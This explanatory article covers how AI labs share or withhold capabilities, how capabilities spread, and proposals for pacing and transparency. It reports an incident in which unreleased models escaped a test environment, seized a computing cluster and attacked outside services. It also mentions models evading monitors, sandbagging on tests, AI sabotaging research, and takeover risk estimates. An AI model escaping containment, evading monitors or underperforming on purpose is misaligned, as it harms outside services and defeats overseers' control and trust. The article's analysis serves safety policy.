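# Coordination between AI labs and the spread of powerful AI capabilities

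## What labs can share or withhold, and how capabilities spread

A handful of companies, or labs, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Each lab decides for itself what to publish, what to sell, what to keep for its own staff and how fast to move, and these decisions affect its rivals. Coordination between labs means making some of these decisions together, through private agreements, common rules or a treaty between governments.

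Most people who argue about coordination have transformative AI in mind, meaning AI able to change the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), illustrates that scale with a hypothetical. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, the decade to 2040 would bring a century of progress. Missile submarines deter attack because no enemy can find them, and the ones the United States plans today might become easy to find before the last of them goes on patrol. Pruet and colleagues do not predict this, and they stress that experts disagree widely about the pace of AI.

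### The leading labs in December 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the leading models, but their order depends on the test. On 17 November, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Nine days later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and AI research. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model were tied for first on the research group Epoch AI's index, with Google closer to the top than at any time since February.

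Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, because its developer has published the trained parameters. The best open-weight models are Chinese, led by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The strongest American one is Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December. Both are months behind the leading companies' models.

These rankings cover only models that outsiders can use. The frontier, the highest level of capability any lab has reached at a given time, also includes internal models, which a lab's own staff use but the lab has not released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who said that both have models far more powerful than their public ones. There is public evidence too. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove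 the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Staff at both companies are now debating whether to keep future models internal permanently. The published scores therefore give outsiders only a lower bound on the frontier.

### Reading off a lag

A follower's lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level of capability. This is also the leader's lead over that follower.

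*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score and the day its developer published its weights. For example, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scores 337 on the Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days.

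By 3 December the figure had risen from 64 days to 93 because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model coming out. Neither model had changed. Open-weight developers took 64 days to reach a certain level, and 93 days is how old that level was by December.

The method also measures the lag from public release. If Anthropic's staff had been using Fable 5.1 for two months (a made-up figure) before the company sold it, the true lag at the frontier would have been about four months. There is a smaller error in the opposite direction, because Artificial Analysis was already testing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 27 October, eight days before the weights came out. The lag varies by subject too. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity and reports a much longer lag for the best open-weight model in that field.

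### What a lab can hand over or keep back

Labs can share safety findings, research methods, access to a running model, the model's weights, or computing power, and each helps a rival in a different way.

Safety findings include the tests that exposed a dangerous behaviour, the ways a model evaded its monitors and the training changes that helped. They let a rival avoid the same accident and usually add little to what its models can do. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes a case from July 2026 in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less complex incidents. A lab that knows how such a breakout happened can check its own test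 environments for the same vulnerability.

Some safety information is also commercially sensitive. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) publishes OpenAI's internal figures for how well its models predict text, a basic measure of progress in the first and largest stage of training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants labs to use this measure in common safety standards, but concedes that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand".

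Research methods include how to build a model, what data to train it on, and which experiments worked or failed. A rival that learns them can skip the experiments. They are probably the easiest of a lab's assets to transfer, because a useful result may fit in a paragraph, and labs guard them closely. METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, studied how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared with most of its key evidence redacted. Anthropic said it was removing material "that could accelerate other AI developers".

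A rival with access to a running model can send it questions and tasks over the internet, while the model stays on the owner's computers. The rival can use the model for its own work, including AI research, and study the answers. The owner can monitor users, refuse some requests and close accounts. It can also offer different levels of access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered in two ways. Anthropic sells it to everyone as Fable, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

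A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. A rival that has them can run as many copies of the model as its computers allow, train it further and strip out its safeguards, all without the original lab seeing. The weights don't include the training recipe, so the rival still has to work out how to build the next model.

Computing power means the specialised chips and data centres that labs use to train and run their models. It lets a rival run more experiments, do larger training runs and run more copies of any model it already has, but it doesn't give the rival any knowledge. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Pruet and colleagues observe that the first labs to reach important thresholds have been those spending enormous sums on computing,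 though better algorithms have also brought fast progress.

A lab can cut off access to a running model or to rented computers if the arrangement goes badly. A decision to share a finding, a method or a set of weights is much harder to correct, because the lab can't take them back.

### How capabilities spread anyway

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the lab that first had it to other developers and users. Some of it happens because a lab chose to share. Much of it happens by other routes:

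- Publication: researchers describe a method in a paper or a blog post, and any competent team can repeat it.
- Staff moves: an engineer who changes employers takes along what is in their head, including the list of things that didn't work.
- Distillation: a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one and so picks up some of the stronger model's abilities.
- Theft: an intruder or an insider copies the weights or the research files.
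- Open-weight release: one developer publishes its weights, and from then on everybody has a model of that level.
- Independent rediscovery: a second team finds the same thing unaided, as happened with public-key cryptography, which (in an example from Pruet and colleagues) British intelligence had discovered and kept secret for years before it appeared in the open literature.
- Cheaper computing: a result that only the richest lab could afford comes within reach of others as costs fall, and according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than for any other transformative technology in history.

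A lab acting alone can slow some of the ways capabilities spread by publishing less, guarding its weights and watching for customers who collect outputs in bulk. IFP proposes that the US government help counter distillation and weight theft, and tighten controls on chip sales. No lab can prevent rediscovery or falling prices, though, so secrecy can only delay the spread.

People outside rival labs also gain when capabilities spread. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to attack the Firefox browser. Bogaart and colleagues report that it produced working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. Barry places the same model six to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity. Anyone with a modest budget can now do the same, and because the model's weights are public, no company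 can stop them by closing their account.

### Recursive self-improvement and the value of a short lead

A lead of two or three months would hardly matter in most industries. The main reason to think it might matter in AI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Better models would then help build their successors faster.

Suppose a follower retraces the leader's path exactly, *L* days behind. The capability gap between them is whatever the leader gained in the last *L* days, which is roughly *L* multiplied by the leader's current rate of progress. While that rate holds steady, a 64-day lag corresponds to the same capability gap. If the rate doubles, the gap doubles too, even though the lag is still 64 days.

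A lead of a given length may already be worth more than it used to be. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the gain. On those figures, a 64-day lead over a follower would be worth somewhere between 83 and 192 days at the old pace. METR's readers can't check most of the evidence behind this range.

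The lag can also grow if the leader uses its best model for research without releasing it, because the follower then has to repeat the leader's work without an equally good assistant. IFP lists a widening gap between internal and public models among the main risks of automated research, because it would concentrate power in one company. Releasing the model helps keep the lag from growing, since the follower can then pay to use it.

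It is harder to say how far the process has gone. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. On a standard exercise in speeding up the code that trains a small model, Anthropic's models improved from about a threefold speedup in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Humans still mostly chose which problems to work on. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, nonetheless told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there is a more than 60% chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

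There are reasons to doubt that automation will speed up AI progress. Speeding up one step moves the bottleneck to another, and Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. IFP notes that Epoch's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026, though METR's assessment is newer and drew on inside access. Full automation might also only maintain the present rate of progress as further gains become harder to find.

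A growing gap in capability does not necessarily mean a growing gap in power. Pruet and colleagues distinguish between a world where AI's usefulness rises smoothly with the resources behind it and one where it jumps at certain thresholds. They illustrate a jump with military planning. Suppose a trap looks like a good move to anyone who plans fewer than ten steps ahead. A side that plans eleven steps ahead can set that trap, and a side that plans nine steps ahead will walk into it. Elsewhere on the scale, two extra steps would make little difference. If AI is like that, a short lead at the right moment could be decisive, and a country about to fall behind has more reason to strike first. If the benefits come gradually, the follower loses little by waiting. Much of the disagreement over what labs should do is therefore about whether AI's benefits come gradually or in jumps.

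### Five views on what labs should do

Advocates of a coordinated slowdown want the labs, and eventually the US and Chinese governments, to limit how fast the frontier advances, on terms each can check. Others want labs to share their internal models, or nearly all their research, with rival labs' researchers so that nobody can build a hidden lead. A third group would restrict the strongest models to vetted users, such as security teams and governments, to give defenders time to prepare before the same capabilities reach everyone. A fourth would merge the leading efforts into one project, reasoning that labs with a common programme have no reason to race each other. Supporters of continued competition and open release think these spread the benefits and keep power dispersed, and that the alternatives would give a few companies or states too much control.

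## The case for slowing down together

Supporters of a coordinated slowdown argue that making advanced AI safe takes time, and that AI is beginning to improve faster than safety work can keep up. A lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so none will do it for long. Any limit on speed therefore has to bind all labs at once.

More than a thousand of the labs' employees have signed a version of this argument. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, had 1,171 signatures in one version, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* put the number above 1,200. The signers include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Pachocki of OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division; and Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. They said that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure"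 not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably made the statement easier to sign.

Pacing means limiting how fast the frontier advances, without necessarily stopping it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compares it to flattening a curve, with developers going faster when security and institutions are keeping up and slower when they are not. Leicht prefers this to a pause, after which AI progress might resume from a worse position. But he complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, so opponents attack things its supporters don't want and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive.

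### Whether more time would make AI safer

People have proposed a pause since at least 2023, and the standard reply was to ask what anyone would do with the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks this was a good reply in 2023, because models could not yet act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Slowing down to study these dangers then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do all of this, so researchers have real failures to examine. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if labs spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend.

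Two things changed Amodei's mind about the pace of AI development. One was recursive self-improvement, which he says has made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The other was the July breakout in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Those agents did little damage, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

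Some of his critics think a year or two is far too little. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that getting the risk very low would take many years. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and doubts that researchers are close to knowing how to align an AI far more capable than people, even with AI's help. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing to China.

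Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to an assumption underlying the whole plan, Amodei's view that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but says Amodei asserts the rest of this view without arguing for it.

Who has to take part in a slowdown also depends on how much time safety work needs. American labs might be able to gain a year by coordinating among themselves, but nobody in this debate thinks they could gain ten years without China.

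### Slowing down alone

Axios describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma. They might all be safer if they all slowed down, but any lab that slows down alone risks losing customers and its place at the frontier. The obvious objection is that the labs can slow down whenever they like, and that asking the government to make them is a way of putting it off.

This objection came up within hours of Amodei publishing his essay on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that day's reactions. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the lab SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but added that "the details need working through". David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, then dared OpenAI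 and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their support was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in their own favour. He had some grounds for suspicion. Congressional elections were 51 days away, voters were worried about AI, and Berkowitz suggests that a public turn to safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules.

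The agreement did not extend to everyone with a stake. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, records that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dissented.

Both companies Sacks named have slowed down somewhat on their own. Altman said the July breakout forced OpenAI to pause model training. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he also promised to follow Anthropic in letting in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access. The article also reports that he said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a new law or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety.

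Anthropic went further in November. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists what the company had done:

- It put off pretraining its next generation of models, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay.
- It stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters for detecting misuse improve.
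- It moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.
- It began a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use the model for research aimed at improving future ones. Safety and security researchers can use it straight away.

These steps can set a lab back against its competitors. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "substantial", because only a few months usually separate the American labs from one another, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than a year. The day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities, according to Constantin. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares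 rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic adopted, and attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. The gap could reflect a company that wants to slow down but fears its rivals, or one that wants credit for caution while giving up little. The two would be hard to tell apart until a law made the longer wait compulsory for everyone. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, interprets the delay as a nudge to other labs and doubts that Anthropic would let them overtake it.

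### Why the limit has to bind everyone

If every lab but one holds back, the public is still exposed to whatever the last one builds, and the labs that held back lose ground to the least careful developer. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei making this argument against relying on self-regulation, including his own company's.

Amodei's September plan therefore has three steps, each involving more parties. First, each frontier lab admits embedded evaluators, who can confirm whether it is keeping its promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. Second, the labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies seek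 agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's. He doesn't insist on that order and expects some steps to be much harder than others.

Amodei also ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both sides test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A joint speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He thinks each side would give up little by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast, and compares the idea to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each country able to deter the other. The comparison is more reassuring if AI's military value rises gradually, because if it jumps at certain thresholds, a small difference in speed could decide which side crosses one first.

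The main objection to a slowdown among American labs alone is that China would catch up. Amodei partly accepts this, saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, puts that lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of China's progress depends on American models and methods.

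### Coordinated pausing, a scheme from 2023

The idea of a joint brake is older than the current alarm about speed. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, designed one that dangerous test results would set off. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
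2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and stops developing and deploying similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research.
3. The other developers hear of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, works out why it failed and puts safeguards in place, possibly with an auditor's help.
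5. Work resumes once the models reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that set off the pause.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has authority over the pause.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides when work resumes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outside testers or both | Nobody formally; public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
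| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, backed by contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest option to start but the least dependable, since a single developer that stays out may be enough to cause severe harm. A contract to pause is more binding, but a developer could pay the penalty and carry on, and an agreement between competitors may break competition law. Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor most promising because it applies the same tests to every developer and has the access to check whether training has stopped. They also considered letting each developer choose its own auditor, but noted that a developer that was falling behind might try to trigger a pause to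 catch up.

The scheme doesn't specify how dangerous a result must be to stop the industry, or which models count as "similar" to the one that failed. Both questions would be hard to settle during an emergency. The scheme also wouldn't restrain a lab whose models improve very fast and pass every test. By 2026 that speed had become the main worry, and the newer proposals try to limit it directly.

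### Amodei's five principles for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, he expects it to bring great benefits, and he believes labs can build it safely. He proposes a US law based on five principles. According to Parekh, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

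Three of these measures would let the government see what labs are doing and step in. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block internal training and use as well as public release, but Amodei wants a defined procedure for such decisions so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. Every frontier lab would also have to let evaluators work inside the company.

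The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. When a lab finishes a model with significantly greater capabilities, it would have to wait before using that model to make future ones more capable. Its researchers would keep working with the previous model in the meantime, so the lab loses only the speed-up from the new one. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one did, a wait of *W* days sets the lab back by *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days of progress at the faster rate.

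If a model made research one and a half times as fast, Anthropic's 14-day wait would set the company back less than five days, and a 90-day wait would set it back 30. If the model tripled the speed of research, the same waits would set it back about nine days and 60 days. These speed-ups are invented, but they show that the limit slows a lab only a little while AI adds little to research, and more as AI takes over the work.

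The fifth principle, pacing, would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Johnson reports that Amodei has two methods in mind. The government could cap the computing power that labs devote to AI research, or it could block labs from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds until their safety and security had improved to match. Amodei prefers the second method because it rewards safety work by letting labs with better safeguards move sooner. He suggests that a new law could empower a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to decide when a pause is warranted. That body would have to judge whether a lab's safeguards are good enough for its models' capabilities, which is much harder than counting chips to enforce a cap on computing power.

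### Four ways to set the pace

Within about a week of the employees' statement, the AI Futures Project drafted four tentative, more detailed options for how the US government could do this. The group would start with the simplest and move towards those that work better but are harder to run, choosing either the second or the third.

The simplest option is a pause, in which the government would order labs to spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside customers. Labs would keep earning money but have no computing power left for training or experiments. A lab that saw the order coming could generate large amounts of training data beforehand and store it until the pause ended. Its engineers could also keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply. The group sees the pause as a stopgap while the government prepares something more sustainable.

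The second option sets minimum shares of computing. A lab would have to devote, for example, 70% to outside customers and 25% to safety research whose results and code it publishes, with limited exceptions. That leaves 5% for making models more capable. The group insists on publication because a regulator can't reliably tell safety research from capability research, and much work is both. A lab that used its safety share to improve its models would be paying for research that its competitors could also use. But labs might then keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the rules were working.

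Labs could get round these floors in several ways. A lab could sell computing to a customer that used it to generate training data and then buy the data, or it could train on the records of what customers did with its models. The group would ban both. If the government adjusted the shares according to how capable the models were, a lab might train a model to do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could detect this by giving the model extra training on research tasks and having AI systems review the lab's work. The floors also don't limit growth, because they are percentages. A lab that doubled its data centres would also double the computing it could use to advance the frontier.

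To project the effect, the group assumes that the floors start when AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. It also assumes that published safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of computing would. Most of the projected extra time comes while AI capabilities are still relatively low. The group would rather have it later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and more capable AI systems could help with the safety work.

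An age limit would shift the delay in that direction. Labs could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei's speed limit works the same way, but this wait is three to four and a half times as long. In the group's model, progress under the age limit is faster at low levels of capability and slower at high ones than under the computing floors. The public would probably get each model before the lab could use it for research, which would give society more warning. The limit would also delay when an AI system could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own aims. People who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid may find the limit easy to accept, since they would expect it to change little.

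Enforcement depends on whether auditors can tell when a model is helping with AI research. The group would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but a lab could then pass off capability work as one of these. If that became a serious problem, the government could drop the exemptions, or allow safety research only within a published share like the one in the second option.

The last option is to cap risk directly. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a lab's operations over a coming period lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The government would combine their estimates and require each lab to stay below a maximum, such as 1% a month. Unlike the previous two options, this would let a lab earn the right to move faster by choosing designs that are safer but less efficient,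 or by withdrawing a model caught misbehaving.

In the group's example, which uses numbers it calls highly uncertain, going from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task would take a year and a half at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A risk cap could reduce that chance to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group converts this into an average of roughly 1% a month for each of three labs, which is rounded up generously. If the labs' risks are independent, three labs at exactly 1% a month would reach a combined 40% after about 17 months, which is less time than the transition would take at full speed. If the slowdown added a year, the average would have to be nearer 0.6%.

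Even the lower figure is extremely high by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules, for example, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A risk cap would also be the easiest of the four to corrupt. Labs would press the assessors to find their models safe, and could reduce near-term risk while neglecting research that helps only years later. A government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, and the company would struggle to prove bias because the assessments are matters of judgement. Shares of computing are a cruder measure, but cheating on them is easier to detect.

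In the group's example, a well-run American slowdown still leaves a 40% chance of takeover. This is the main reason its members want to turn any domestic scheme into an international one, which they think could gain years or even decades. They are confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI reaches Automated Coder, for which their median forecasts range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to begin it now, but all support moderate trials immediately, preferably with a published safety share of 5 to 20%.

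## The case for opening models and research to rivals

Most of the slowdown proposals need a regulator who can judge how capable a model is, how safe it is or what its lab is using it for. Others would give labs less reason to rush. If every advance reached a lab's rivals at once, being first would be worth less. Two proposals from 2026 rest on this idea. Internal model transparency would require a lab that uses a new model internally to let researchers at rival labs use it too. Total research transparency would open nearly all AI research, experiments and training runs to everyone.

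### Bostrom's warning about openness

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017), the best-known early analysis of openness, is less hopeful. It argues that if developers published their code, algorithms and ideas as promptly as they could, they would differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them would end up close to the frontier, and the leader's margin would shrink.

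A developer can use its lead to make its system safer. Suppose it has a working system but needs six more months to build and test the means of controlling it. With a year's lead, it can take the six months and stay ahead. In a close race, the same delay would let a less careful developer take the lead. A safe system might also run far slower than an unsafe one, and only a developer with a comfortable lead could accept that. The more competitors there are near the frontier, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without safeguards.

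Bostrom thought openness would make it harder for one developer to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. He was unsure whether a rule requiring openness would speed up research or slow it down. Firms might invest less in ideas that anyone can copy, but they would still have some reasons to invest, because copying takes time and a firm may own something that the new idea makes more valuable. For example, a mining company that invents a way to reach its own difficult ore still profits after others copy the method. Bostrom favoured openness about safety techniques and about developers' goals.

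The 2026 proposals rely on sharing to weaken the motive to invest in getting ahead, an effect Bostrom was unsure about. Whether it does so largely depends on what the winner of the race would get. If the first developer to finish gains lasting power, sharing everything up to that point only puts more developers in a position to win. To remove the motive to race, developers would also have to share the system that confers that power.

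### What labs do at present

Labs now have good reasons to keep their best tools from one another. On 1 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had withdrawn OpenAI's access to Claude. According to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), Anthropic had discovered OpenAI engineers using its programming tool, Claude Code, to test GPT-5, which OpenAI was about to release. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to develop competing products (The Decoder, *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*). OpenAI replied that it had used the access for standard model comparisons and to improve safety.

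Two months earlier, Anthropic had cut off Windsurf, which makes programming software, mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying it. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes co-founder Jared Kaplan as saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. In both cases, Anthropic turned away paying customers for models it was selling to the public, and a lab has even more reason to withhold a stronger internal model.

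### Internal model transparency

Internal model transparency would make that refusal illegal. Its proponents explain the effect with a simplified example in which Google DeepMind is strong in science and Anthropic in coding.

1. DeepMind's Gemini earns an A for scientific research and a B− for coding. Anthropic raises Claude to an A− for coding.
2. Anthropic then uses Claude to build a new Claude that earns an A+ for science, and so beats DeepMind in DeepMind's own field. A lab that automates AI research can do this in any field, so the others feel they have to automate it too.
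3. Under the rule, DeepMind's researchers can use the same Claude. Anthropic's coding model no longer gives it an advantage in building the next model.
4. DeepMind also has better data on scientific tasks, which it doesn't have to share. With Claude and that data, it can build a better science model than Anthropic can.

DeepMind has gained from Anthropic's spending on coding, but Anthropic has gained nothing from DeepMind's spending on data. Each lab would therefore prefer to let someone else pay for the coding model and to invest in things it can keep to itself. If they all do this, the work that drives recursive self-improvement gets less money and slows down, even though no one has ordered a slowdown.

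Suppose a new model makes research one and a half times as fast. A lab that keeps the model to itself gains half a day's work on its rivals every day. If all the labs have it, none gains a lead from it, but the whole field moves one and a half times as fast. A rule requiring labs to share their models therefore slows AI down only if it weakens the incentive to invest, and investment later falls by enough to offset this speedup.

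Proponents concede that the rule would probably speed up the field at first, because it would bring lagging labs back into the race. Bostrom worried about the race tightening in this way, and it is harder for many labs to agree on a slowdown than for a few. If AI begins to improve itself within a year or two, as many supporters of pacing expect, the early speed-up could come at the worst time and the later slowdown might come too late to help.

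Labs could also undermine the rule while appearing to follow it, by serving rivals a weakened version of the model or charging so much that nobody uses it. Proponents think a regulator can solve these problems but don't say how. A price cap would require somebody to work out what serving the model costs, and a lab that is short of computing power, as Kaplan said Anthropic was, would have a plausible excuse for serving its rivals slowly. Somebody would also have to verify that the lab and its rivals get the same model.

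The rule is also limited because it removes one motive for automating research but leaves perhaps the larger one, which is that coding models earn a great deal of money. Anthropic's revenue has grown quickly largely because businesses pay for them. Under the rule, a lab would still build better coding models for its customers, and those models would still help its AI research.

Opening internal models to rivals would have benefits even if it slowed nothing down. No lab could easily build up a hidden lead, and safety teams at other labs could test models that only the owner's staff can see now. OpenAI used the model at the centre of the July breakout only for research. With access to it, researchers at Anthropic or DeepMind might have found its faults first. But the rule would also give several hundred or several thousand more people access to a model that its own makers consider too dangerous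 to release.

A narrower version would open the model only to outside safety researchers and evaluators. *Model access for third parties* argues for giving them the same access as lab staff. It expects public models to trail the best internal ones by three to six months, and suggests that AI's boost to insiders' work could grow from 2 to 60 times its boost to outsiders' work. If so, equal access might help outside organisations more than having ten times as many staff. This version would not weaken the incentive to race, since rival labs would get nothing.

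American law alone could impose internal model transparency, because the race it addresses is mainly between American companies. The drawback is that Chinese labs could keep automating their research while American labs lost some of their lead. Proponents think China would readily join an international version, because it would favour those behind in the race.

### Total research transparency

The second proposal goes much further and assumes that the United States and China have already made a deal. It comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, whose options for pacing appear in the previous section. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July. The scenario describes what the group thinks governments should do, according to its announcement, *AI 2040 Plan A*. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than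 people, from 2030 to 2040. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, listed transparency second among the plan's principles, after buying time.

Under the plan, companies would still own and run their data centres. They would run approved models for customers in inference centres, and do experiments and training in separate research centres, where American and Chinese auditors would make sure that each company logs what it does. Nobody could read the model weights, some of the training data or certain technical settings, but anyone could request almost everything else, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. Anything they obtained would also go into a free public database, so most algorithms would become public at once. The public could also buy computing time in the research centres and experiment on half-trained models with the same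 access as the labs' own researchers.

To protect the weights, the plan caps the data leaving a research centre at about one megabyte a second, and users would bid for a share of that bandwidth. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, so a thief with the whole channel could still extract it in under 12 days. The plan would therefore also depend on someone noticing disguised weights in the public record of outgoing data.

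The group compared this regime with three others, and made rough guesses at how much algorithmic progress would leak under the first three.

| Regime | Who sees the research | New training runs | Algorithms that leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total research transparency | Everyone, almost immediately | Allowed | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a guarded site; outsiders may get redacted reports | Allowed | About 47% |
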